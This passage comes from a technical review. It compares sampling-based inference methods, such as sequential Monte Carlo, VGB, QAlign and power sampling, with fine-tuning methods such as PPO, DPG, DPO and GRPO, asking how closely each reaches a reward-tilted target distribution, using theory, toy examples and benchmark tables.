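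For sufficiently large H, the method therefore needs more than log H/(4 log log H) particles. When H is a million steps, the formula gives only 1.3, so the bound has no practical effect at current response lengths. But it shows that extra particles cannot always replace information from later in the response.

VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, uses later information by deleting tokens. It is a random walk over partial responses that either adds a token, with probability proportional to p0 × ψ for the extended response, or removes the last token, with probability proportional to the current ψ. In the long run, the walk adds a given token to a given partial response as often as it removes it, at a rate proportional to p0 × ψ for the extended response. A complete response has only one neighbour, the same response without its last token, so the walk visits complete responses in proportion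 to the target, p0(y) exp(r(y)/β). Errors in the twist affect how long the walk takes to settle, but not its final distribution over complete responses.

If the twist is within a factor of 1 + ε of ψ*, the walk gets within δ of the target after roughly H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) moves. The walk may stop at an incomplete response and have to run again, which raises the total to about H³. A modified walk brings it back to H². SMC with restarts has a comparable guarantee and can extend all its particles at once, so it needs only H rounds per run, while VGB must make its moves one at a time.

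*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* analyzes another correction, which uses complete responses from single-particle guided sampling as proposals in a Metropolis–Hastings chain. When the Bellman error is of order 1/H, the required number of chain updates grows only with log(1/δ).

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB against single-particle guided sampling with learned twists. On the task that forbids c, VGB had a lower KL divergence to the target, and its advantage grew with length. They also had Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, write test cases for a Python function, and compared 1,000 valid outputs per method in each of 20 repetitions. The error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for guided sampling. The distribution of test-case types showed no clear difference, and the share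 of distinct outputs was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. They acknowledge that most of the gains required more computation.

### Losing good beginnings

A process reward model's errors can be especially damaging early in a response. Giannone and colleagues took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens to 128 competition mathematics problems and compared the model's scores with the measured chance that each would end in a correct answer. The scores were consistently too high. This does harm when scores differ widely between particles but barely predict how the solutions will end. Resampling then fills the pool with copies of the few particles that scored well early, and correct lines of reasoning with low early scores are lost. Overrating every particle by the same factor would be harmless, because the factor cancels in resampling.

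Giannone and colleagues' remedy flattens the resampling probabilities during the first half of the steps whenever the effective sample size falls to half its maximum or less. On 128 problems from MATH500, a set of competition math problems, this raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a gain of eight problems, and from 70.3% to 71.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model, a gain of one problem. An optional, limited form of lookahead generates one further step for each particle and uses its score before resampling. Giannone and colleagues also found that runs with a higher effective sample size were more often correct, which may be partly because easy problems could produce both equal scores across particles and correct answers.

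The usual multinomial resampling can lose particles even when their weights are equal, because it draws each new particle independently and some get no copies by chance. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, calculate that with 16 equally weighted particles, an average of only 10.3 have descendants after one round. If resampling took place at every token, all 16 particles would descend from a single ancestor after roughly 30 rounds. Systematic resampling, which is less random, keeps every particle when the weights are equal but still drops many when they are unequal. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) notes that a particle whose expected number of copies is 0.3 disappears 70% of the time.

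The effective sample size does not detect this loss, because multinomial resampling gives all survivors equal weight, which returns the measure to its maximum just as distinct lineages disappear. Ahmadi and colleagues counted lineages directly in two diffusion language models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With 16 particles, an average of 5.2 starting lineages survived in LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 in Dream-7B. The weights came from the models' own confidence rather than an external reward, but copying removes lineages in the same way wherever the weights come from. If all 16 final particles share one ancestor, they are variations on the same beginning, so independent responses require separate runs, as they do with reweighting.

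Chopthin resampling reduces the loss by letting survivors keep unequal weights. It splits only the heaviest particles, drops only some of the lightest, and keeps the largest resulting weight within about 5.8 times the smallest. Ahmadi and colleagues combine it with a floor that raises any weight below 1/N of the largest. In LLaDA-1.5, the number of surviving lineages rose from 5.2 to 10.0. The share of problems for which at least one particle was correct rose in all twelve settings, by 1.8 to 25.6 percentage points. Chopthin alone preserves the target, but the floor does not. With 16 particles, the floor could move at most 48% of the total weight in one step, and the measured amounts were about a tenth of that.

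### Testing the theory on language models

A test of fidelity needs a target that can be sampled directly. Golowich and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base model and with another prompt as the target. The reward for a text was its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base model. The same ratio, computed for any beginning of a text, gives the optimal twist for that beginning.

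Their first experiment tested how errors in the twist affect sampling. The base and target prompts were the same request for a short story, and 50 different twists steered early tokens towards other styles, such as a news article. This distortion faded to zero by the last of the 64 tokens. For each twist, they ran SMC 200 times with 32 particles. The KL divergence of the target from the twist's distribution halfway through the text correlated with the sampling error at 0.81. A second experiment used perfect twists and 32-token texts, and varied how far the target prompt's outputs lay from the base model's. The error again increased with the divergence. In a third experiment, with 2 to 128 particles, SMC had lower error than both best-of-n and guided sampling without resampling between particles.

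These results support the theory's choice of quantities more than its numerical bound. Golowich and colleagues measured error by comparing average token log-probabilities under the two prompts, but different distributions can have the same averages. They used KL divergence instead of chi-squared divergence because the chi-squared estimates were too noisy, and they acknowledge that 32 particles are too few to bring the full output distribution close to the target. The chi-squared divergences were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem provided no guarantee for these runs.

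The next experiment compared SMC with best-of-n on mathematics problems, using a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the twist. Each method ran 100 trials per problem, with 32 particles for SMC and 32 samples for best-of-n. On MATH500, with resampling about every 64 tokens, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems. The same was true for most problems from AIME, a harder competition, with blocks of 128 tokens. SMC used extra computation, however, because it also scores partial solutions. It returned the particle with the highest final score, so it was searching for a correct answer rather than sampling from the target distribution.

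For ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues also made the process reward model's scores sharper or flatter and measured the effect on fidelity and accuracy. This time they evaluated a random particle from the final pool instead of the best one. Sharper scores often moved the twist's distribution further from the target's while raising accuracy, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some correct ones. Losing correct solutions can reduce fidelity without reducing accuracy, because the target is the base model's distribution over all correct solutions and accuracy requires only one of them.

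This is consistent with the results of Giannone and colleagues, who flattened the scores only in the first half of a solution and only when the pool had become too uneven. But it means accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity.

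## How close does fine-tuning come to the target?

Fine-tuning has to store its approximation of p* in a network's weights, and the trained model usually ends up some distance from the target. Five things contribute to that distance:

- The network may be unable to represent the target, however long training lasts.
- The loss determines which of the distributions it can represent counts as closest.
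- Training learns only from the responses that it encounters.
- Optimization may stop early or follow a faulty gradient.
- Users send prompts that were not in the training data.

Rejection sampling and reweighting share only one of fine-tuning's five sources of error, the dependence on which responses are sampled. The other four come from using a trained network in place of the target distribution p*.

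### Two losses for the same target

Policy-gradient training, the usual method in RLHF, samples responses from the current model π and adjusts their log-probabilities according to their scores. If the score includes the KL penalty, this minimizes KL(π || p*). Apart from a baseline, training raises the log-probability of each sampled response y in proportion to log(p*(y)/π(y)), or lowers it if this is negative.

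*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) introduced distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes KL(p* || π) instead. Ordinary supervised training on samples from p* would do the same, but such samples are hard to get. DPG therefore samples responses from π and multiplies each one's contribution to the training update by its importance weight, p*(y)/π(y). The unknown constant Z only rescales the training steps.

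To compare the losses, suppose a model writes letters whose greeting and sign-off can each be formal or informal. The target makes both formal with probability 0.59, both informal with probability 0.39, and mixes them 2% of the time, split evenly between the two kinds of mixture. A crude model that chooses the greeting and the sign-off independently cannot reproduce this. Its best fit depends on the loss:

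| Model | Formal | Informal | Mixed | KL(π \|\| p*) | KL(p* \|\| π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for KL(π \|\| p*) | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 2.41 |
| Best for KL(p* \|\| π) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.58 |

Minimizing KL(π || p*) avoids mixed letters by dropping the informal ones, whereas minimizing KL(p* || π) keeps both styles but leaves nearly half the letters mixed. KL(π || p*) also has a local minimum of 0.88 nats at a model that writes almost only informal letters, so the starting point can determine which style the model keeps.

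A real language model reads its own greeting before writing the sign-off, so it can represent this target exactly, and both losses then reach zero at the same model. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this point to dispute the common rule that minimizing KL(π || p*) fits a single mode while minimizing KL(p* || π) covers them all. In their simulations, a single bell curve fitted to a two-mode target followed the rule, but a flexible table of probabilities covered both modes under either loss.

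The losses still differ for a flexible model that has not reached the optimum. Suppose the model matches greetings to sign-offs correctly but starts only 1% of letters informally, where the target starts 40% that way. KL(π || p*) is then 0.46 nats and KL(p* || π) is 1.18. If the model starts one letter in a million informally, the values are 0.51 and 4.85. As the informal share approaches zero, the first loss stays below about 0.51 nats, while the second grows without limit.

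### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains on recorded comparisons and needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rearranging the formula for the target gives

r(y) = β log( p*(y)/p0(y) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the normalizing constant Z cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reward with β log(π(y)/p0(y)) and fits π to people's choices. The result is exactly the target p* if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the network is flexible enough to represent p*, and there are unlimited comparisons linking all the responses to one another.

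The last condition is hard to meet. If the comparisons in the toy case cover A, B and C but never D, the loss constrains only the ratios among their probabilities. A model that returns D 90% of the time can then have the same loss as p*. Small samples cause a different problem. People prefer D to C 88% of the time, so three comparisons of the two will all favour D with probability 0.68. If they do, and no other comparisons involve D, the loss keeps falling as D's probability approaches one.

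### What a network can represent

An autoregressive model generates text one token at a time, normally computing each next-token distribution in time that grows polynomially with the length of the text. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on such models, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Under that assumption, there is a base model and a yes-or-no constraint, both computable in polynomial time, such that no polynomial-time autoregressive model can match the base model's distribution filtered by the constraint.

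The proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by a proposed value, 1 (true) or 0 (false), for each variable. The base model gives every such text nonzero probability, and the constraint accepts a text if the values make the formula true. For "(x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3)", it accepts the values 1, 1, 0 and rejects 0, 1, 0. After filtering, only formulas that have a solution can appear.

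Suppose an autoregressive model matched this filtered distribution. We could give it a formula without values for its variables and multiply the next-token probabilities it assigns to the formula's tokens. The product would be positive if the formula had a solution and zero otherwise, so we could decide in polynomial time whether any formula has a solution, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

The complexity argument depends on the difference between zero probability and a very small one. Kim and colleagues define an autoregressive model as one that ends each step with a softmax, a function that turns finite scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Under that definition, no model can match a target that gives zero probability to any output the model could write, whether or not P = NP. The complexity argument therefore matters for models that can also assign tokens zero probability.

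*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which inspired this proof, contains a result that does not depend on zero probabilities. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, the paper constructs a distribution that gives every text positive probability, but whose next-token probabilities no compact autoregressive model can approximate to within any constant factor, even with unlimited training data and computation. A model is compact here if its number of parameters grows at most polynomially with text length.

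Neither theorem shows that typical alignment targets are unreachable, because both concern specially built distributions and texts of unlimited length. They also give no lower bound on the average divergence, since a model could be badly wrong about hard formulas and still be close to the target if those formulas were rare. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most distributions with easily checked constraints are affected.

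Kim and colleagues mention some easy cases, such as constraints that require a particular opening, and simple word-counting models combined with rules about which words may appear. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) adds any constraint that depends only on the start of the text, up to a fixed length. But for ordinary neural networks, even banning one word is difficult. To avoid "malaria" without distorting the rest of the distribution, a model must make sentences about the risks of mosquitoes less likely before the word comes up. Kim and colleagues know of no exact method for this, though they have not proved that none exists.

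The theorem also doesn't make sampling efficient. If a user's prompt contains a formula with 50 variables and one solution, and the base model guesses values uniformly, rejection sampling needs about 10¹⁵ draws on average. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text can help if the model writes it before the visible text. For example, a model can easily choose the values first and then write a formula that they satisfy, but it can't do this when the user supplies the formula.

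A target may be hard to learn even if the model can represent it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies a simple class of autoregressive models that can only approximate the source of their training data. Under a cryptographic assumption, finding the best achievable approximation takes more than polynomial time. This result does not transfer directly to alignment training, because the proof does not cover learners that can look up the source's probabilities, and in alignment training the target's probabilities are known up to the constant Z.

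Because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, fine-tuning can never completely eliminate a response that the base model could produce, as Kim and colleagues point out. If a forbidden token keeps a probability of one in a million at each step, about one in every thousand 1,000-token responses will contain it. For a yes-or-no target, any probability on a forbidden response makes KL(π || p*) infinite. KL(p* || π) is only 0.001 nats for a model that fails once in a thousand responses and otherwise matches the target, so it is the more usable loss for strict constraints.

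### Responses that training never samples

DPG penalizes missing modes only on average. When the letter-writing model produces one informal letter in a million, each has an importance weight of about 400,000. Weight times probability gives an average signal of 0.4, which equals the target's share of informal letters. But about 90% of the time, a batch of 100,000 draws contains no informal letters, so the update has no information about the missing style. This is the same weight degeneracy that occurs in sampling, but it affects the training gradient instead of the final sample. Policy-gradient training also learns nothing about the missing style from these batches, and its signal is weaker when an informal letter does appear, at log(400,000), or 12.9.

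Kim and colleagues encountered this limit when they required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to contain "amazing". Only 0.23% of the model's texts did, so supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples would get about 23 examples from 10,000 draws. DPG starts with the same low rate, but it samples from the model as it trains, so useful examples become more common as the model improves. To get through the slow early phase, they first prompted the model to include the word, which gave them a better proposal distribution in Monte Carlo terms, and fine-tuned it on the successful outputs.

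Sampling from a model that keeps changing can also make training unstable. Parshakova and colleagues found that the simplest version of DPG had difficulty converging, so they sampled from a frozen copy of the model instead and replaced it only when the new model did better on validation data. They tested this on random 30-bit strings that had to contain a fixed pattern. Averaged over several patterns and settings, cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability) on test strings was within 2% of what they got by training on exact samples from the target. This is good evidence that DPG can work, but the constraint was easy to represent and the networks were small.

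Training can use many more draws than a single user request can. In the toy case, eight draws from the base model contain a D 7.7% of the time, while 8,000 draws contain 80 Ds on average. Training can also build on partial successes if the reward gives credit for them, and what the model learns from one prompt can carry over to others. But if a good response has a base probability of one in a billion and no similar response earns extra reward, training is as unlikely to find it as best-of-n is.

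### Why trained models lose variety

Models trained by reinforcement learning often give less varied answers than their base models. Researchers disagree about the cause, partly because they use "collapse" to mean different things.

Korbak and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses, and they credit the KL term with preventing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this claim formally. With a positive KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every response that the base model can produce. GX-Chen and colleagues accept the same formula but set a higher standard, that every high-reward response should have a high probability. They argue that under common settings, the target itself does not meet this standard.

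A small β is one reason. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is about 10⁴³ times as likely under the target. In the toy case, where β = 0.1, D is about 54 million times as likely as C. All four responses still have positive probability, so Korbak and colleagues are right in their sense of the word, but a user would see only D.

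The other reason is that the target preserves the base model's ratio between answers with equal rewards. If C and D both pass a yes-or-no test, their ratio stays at 9 to 1 at every β. Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider this an advantage over self-distillation, which can widen the gap, but GX-Chen and colleagues consider it a fault because lowering β never makes the rarer correct answer more likely relative to the common one. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about which distribution is desirable.

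GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that the target makes them equally likely. In the yes-or-no toy case with β = 1, D receives a bonus of log 9, or about 2.2. This target is not necessarily better for long texts, because it gives every accepted text the same weight, however unnatural its wording, and a checker that tests only the final answer may accept far more strange texts than sensible ones.

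GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer "1" or "2" at random, with equal reward for either. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already preferred. With the changed rewards, many runs gave both answers almost equally often. The target alone does not fully explain the failures, because with equal rewards it would have kept the base model's ratio of "1" to "2". Unless the base model almost never said "2", something in training must have widened the gap.

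Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyze idealized training that maximizes expected reward over a softmax, and show that the ratio between two outcomes i and j changes according to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Of two equally good outcomes, the likelier one therefore gets the larger push. In the toy case, suppose C and D earn a reward of 1 and A and B earn 0. Following these dynamics from the base model until 99% of responses pass raises the ratio of C to D from 9 to about 740. Stopping early, at a pass rate of 99%, would already be too late to preserve it.

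Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable applies to maximizing expected reward without a KL term. With the term, C's penalty grows faster than D's once the ratio of C to D exceeds 9, and the optimum is again 9 to 1. A simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues fits this. They used GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, to train a policy on a task with two equally rewarded regions. The policy covered both regions at every positive β they tried. But the correction can be slow because the push on D is proportional to D's current probability, so a weak penalty may not restore D before training ends.

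To counter the loss of variety, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its frequency among the sampled responses. They compared this method against GRPO with a KL penalty on HypoSpace, a set of problems with many known valid answers. The share of valid answers the model found rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in 3D reconstruction, and from 10% to 61% in Boolean logic. But the method also changes the target, making probabilities proportional to rewards, so the gains do not show whether the original loss of variety came from the old target or from the path training took.

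The KL penalty itself may also introduce errors. Training programs estimate the penalty from sampled tokens, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate can still produce a wrong gradient. The simplest estimator, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, gives the right gradient when it is part of the reward, but when it is part of the loss, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise without keeping the models close. A second, lower-variance estimator gives a biased gradient in either place. In training runs on mathematics problems, training was stable with this estimator in the loss but broke down with it in the reward.

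GRPO normally puts the second estimator in the loss. For a one-token response, this gives the gradient of KL(p0 || π), the reverse of the intended penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this reversed penalty as β p0(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case with β = 1, D's probability is 0.71, compared with 0.21 under p*. Two programs with the same reward and β can therefore have very different targets.

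These explanations are compatible. The rewards, β and the form of the penalty determine how varied the optimum is, while the update rule and the gradient estimates affect whether a run reaches it. Comparing the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses provides a partial test. If their ratio is the same in the trained model as in the base model, the loss of variety is consistent with the intended target. If the ratio has become much more extreme, as in the toy calculation, training has moved away from that target.

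### Prompts outside training

The training loss is an average over the training prompts, so an average divergence of 0.1 nats could mean 0.1 on every prompt, or 5 nats on one prompt in fifty and none on the rest. The loss gives no direct guarantee for new prompts, where the result depends on how the network generalizes. A sampler scores responses to the new prompt itself, so it can correct the base model there if the reward is still reliable and some of the sampled responses are good.

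Missing modes can matter more on new prompts than on familiar ones. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which some valid routes were shorter and easier than others. The self-distilled model was accurate on graphs like those in training, but it failed completely on a harder set, where missing connections left fewer valid routes, because it had learned to rely on the easy ones. Self-distillation has a different target from p*, so this result does not cleanly measure generalization error, but it shows that a model can lose a strategy and still be highly accurate on familiar prompts.

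Optimization errors can also carry over to new prompts. Shah and colleagues trained models on mathematics, then tested them on mathematics and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. Models trained with unbiased KL gradients performed better both in mathematics and in the other subjects.

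## What do direct comparisons show?

Comparisons of sampling and fine-tuning usually report average reward or accuracy, but two methods can match on either metric and still produce different distributions. Best-of-1,000 sampling can have nearly the same average reward as the target distribution p* with a much narrower spread of rewards. A model that repeats one correct proof can be as accurate as a model that produces many different ones. A direct test measures the KL divergence between each method's output distribution and p*. Computing this divergence requires the normalizing constant Z, which cancels in training and sampling.

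### Bounding Z from both sides

Let P(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) be the unnormalized target. For a model π whose probabilities we can compute, such as a fine-tuned one, the two divergences are

KL(π || p*) = E_π[ log( π(y)/P(y) ) ] + log Z,

KL(p* || π) = E_p*[ log( P(y)/π(y) ) ] − log Z.

Samples are enough to estimate both averages, so the only remaining unknown is log Z. Underestimating log Z by 0.5 nats makes the first divergence appear 0.5 nats too small and the second 0.5 nats too large.

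Zhao and colleagues estimate lower and upper bounds on log Z. For the lower bound, they draw K responses from a proposal, average the importance weights, and take the log. The average weight equals Z in expectation, but because the log is concave, the expected log is at most log Z. If the proposal almost never produces the responses that are likely under the target, the estimate can be far too low and still vary little between runs.

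For the upper bound, one of the K responses is an exact sample from the target and the other K − 1 come from the proposal. This changes each pool's probability in proportion to its average weight, so a pool averaging twice Z becomes twice as likely. The expected log of the average weight therefore rises to at least log Z. The exact sample is essential because it supplies heavily weighted responses as often as they occur under the target, even if the proposal rarely produces them. SMC also keeps at least one copy of the exact sample at every resampling step.

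In the toy case, log Z is 0.966. With the base model as the proposal and K = 1, the lower bound is 0.520, the average reward under the base model, and the upper bound is 1.648, the average reward under the target. With K = 2 the bounds tighten to 0.638 and 1.436, and both converge to log Z as K grows. They hold on average over many runs, so an estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of log Z.

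The bounds can also test a sampler directly. The gap between the two bounds is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the returned response's distribution and p*, so a small gap shows that the sampler is accurate. This avoids computing the probability that SMC returns a given response, which is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible pool.

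The drawback is that this requires exact target samples, which are what a sampler is meant to produce. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks where they could get them, either through long runs of rejection sampling or by simulation. For one task, they had a model generate 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as fixed. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the model's distribution of openings given that continuation.

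### Three experiments with small models

Zhao and colleagues first tested the bounds on a rare event. The base model was TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, and the target was its distribution over stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story, and pools of reweighted base-model draws generally contained none. SMC with learned twists eventually brought the bounds together, even with the base model as the proposal. A proposal that used the twists to choose each token needed orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling then made no difference.

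They then measured how close a single draw comes to the target for three kinds of trained distribution:

- a twisted proposal, which draws each token in proportion to the base model's probability times a learned twist;
- a model trained by distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes KL(p* || π);
- a model trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, which here minimizes KL(π || p*).

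The first task weighted TinyStories' outputs by the classifier's probability of toxicity. The second used GPT-2 Medium, another small model, to continue "I bought this", and weighted the results by the probability that they were one-star reviews. The third was infilling, with 15 missing tokens and an average over 2,000 continuations. The table gives divergences in nats:

| Task | Divergence | Twisted proposal | DPG | PPO |
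|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | KL(π \|\| p*) | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| | KL(p* \|\| π) | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | KL(π \|\| p*) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| | KL(p* \|\| π) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Infilling | KL(π \|\| p*) | 23.93 | 13.27 | 19.37 |
| | KL(p* \|\| π) | 8.87 | 4.90 | 14.07 |

A contrastive method learns these twists by raising their values on the beginnings of target samples and lowering them on beginnings that the twists produce too often. One of three other learning methods did somewhat better on infilling, but none did better on the other tasks.

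On toxic stories, PPO is closest to the target by the divergence it minimizes and farthest by the other, as expected from a loss that tolerates missing modes. The difference matters most for infilling. If every continuation had the average divergence, the exponential law's threshold for correcting the model by reweighting would be about 130 draws for DPG, 7,000 for the twisted proposal and 1.3 million for PPO. On infilling, DPG and the twists had the advantage of training on exact target samples, while PPO trained only on its own outputs.

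All three columns of the table describe a single draw from something trained, so the table does not compare a many-particle sampler with a fine-tuned model. The models are also tiny and the texts short, so this is early evidence that may not carry over to current systems.

### A Metropolis–Hastings chain against preference training

With larger models, the available comparisons mostly use task scores. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduced QAlign, which runs a Metropolis–Hastings chain whose long-run distribution is p*. At each step it picks a random position in the current response y, lets the base model rewrite everything from there on, and accepts the new response y′ with probability

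min( 1, exp( (r(y′) − r(y))/β ) × length(y)/length(y′) ).

The length ratio corrects for the number of positions where a rewrite could start. QAlign returns the most common answer along the chain or, for open-ended tasks, the response that shares the most wording with the others. Its output is therefore a consensus of samples drawn approximately from the target distribution, rather than a single sample.

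The main test used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, an open family of models. QAlign started from the version with supervised fine-tuning only and used the family's reward model. Its rival was the version with further training by direct preference optimization (DPO) on 271,000 preference pairs. Every method used 1,024 responses per question, and the scores are percentages:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
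|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Reward-weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| DPO with majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. Faria and Smith conclude that QAlign outperforms DPO. QAlign's average is higher, but DPO is narrowly ahead on three of the five benchmarks, and without TruthfulQA the averages are nearly tied at 70.9 and 70.7.

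Each QAlign step rewrites half a response on average, so a chain of 1,024 steps generates about half as many tokens as 1,024 independent responses, but the steps must run in sequence. DPO training took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which Faria and Smith leave out of their plots of error against computation.

Comparing QAlign with the reward-weighted vote is more informative about fidelity. The vote reweights samples from the base model by exp(r/β), so with unlimited samples and the same β it would reach the same decisions as QAlign. After 1,024 samples, the two methods are still 26 points apart on IFEval, so at least one of them is far from its limit. Weight degeneracy is a likely reason, because when a few responses hold most of the weight, the vote behaves much like best-of-n, which also did badly on IFEval.

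### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

*Reasoning with Sampling*, by Karan and Du, compares reinforcement learning with a sampler that uses no reward. The sampler targets the power distribution, proportional to p0(y)^α with α above 1, which makes likely responses even more likely. This is p* with the base model's log-probability as the reward and α = 1 + 1/β. In the toy case with α = 4, power sampling returns A 94% of the time and D about once in 14 million draws, whereas the reward-based target at β = 1 returns D 21% of the time. Power sampling can match reinforcement learning only where the base model's most likely responses are also the good ones.

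The power distribution also differs from ordinary low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose a response can start with token A, which leads to one ending with probability 0.4, or token B, which leads to three endings with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution picks A 57% of the time because it squares the probabilities of whole responses before adding them. Low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities before squaring, so it picks A only 31% of the time.

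Karan and Du sampled with α = 4 and ten Metropolis–Hastings updates for each 192-token block. Their rival models had trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. HumanEval consists of programming problems and GPQA of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
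| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

A third model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. It improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that benchmark by 25 points, but low temperature alone accounts for 19 of them. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, 60 points on HumanEval, mostly reflects a poor training run, because training had made the Phi model worse than its base.

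Even in this experiment, GRPO and power sampling had similar scores but different response distributions. Karan and Du plotted the likelihood of the MATH500 responses under the base model. GRPO's responses were bunched at the top of the range, while the power samples were more spread out.

Later work made the sampler faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the chain with particles and reports comparable accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues concentrate the chain's updates on uncertain positions, where they argue the power distribution mainly differs from the base model.

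Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, question whether these samplers reach the power distribution. With 64 particles, the effective sample size of Power-SMC fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final particles had only six distinct beginnings among them. On one problem they examined closely, the likelihood of Power-SMC's outputs hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although the target distribution changes a great deal.

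They therefore aimed at the same distribution by fine-tuning, with the base model's log-probability as the reward. For comparison they also ran a crude search that keeps the 4 likeliest of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens and copies them. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to Zhao and colleagues' design, because it gives samplers and a fine-tuned model one explicit target. The MATH500 scores at α = 4 were:

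| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Crude search | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | failed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The crude search nearly matches Power-SMC, which supports Talwar and colleagues' view that Power-SMC works by selecting likely responses rather than by sampling its target. On GPQA, the search did worse than Power-SMC with every model, but an even simpler method, best-of-n by average token log-probability, did slightly better.

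Fine-tuning failed on the plain Qwen2.5-7B because the model collapsed into very short responses. Short texts have higher total probability, so the power distribution favours them. Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers avoid this problem only because they never converge. If so, a sampler that matched the power distribution more closely would have produced worse answers.

The case that fine-tuning comes closer to the target is plausible but incomplete. The training loss equals KL(π || target) minus the log of the target's normalizing constant. Because that constant is unknown, the loss shows whether the model is getting closer to the target but not how far away it still is. Two-sided bounds would supply the constant, but they need an exact sample from the target, and rejection sampling from a power distribution over long responses would accept almost no samples.

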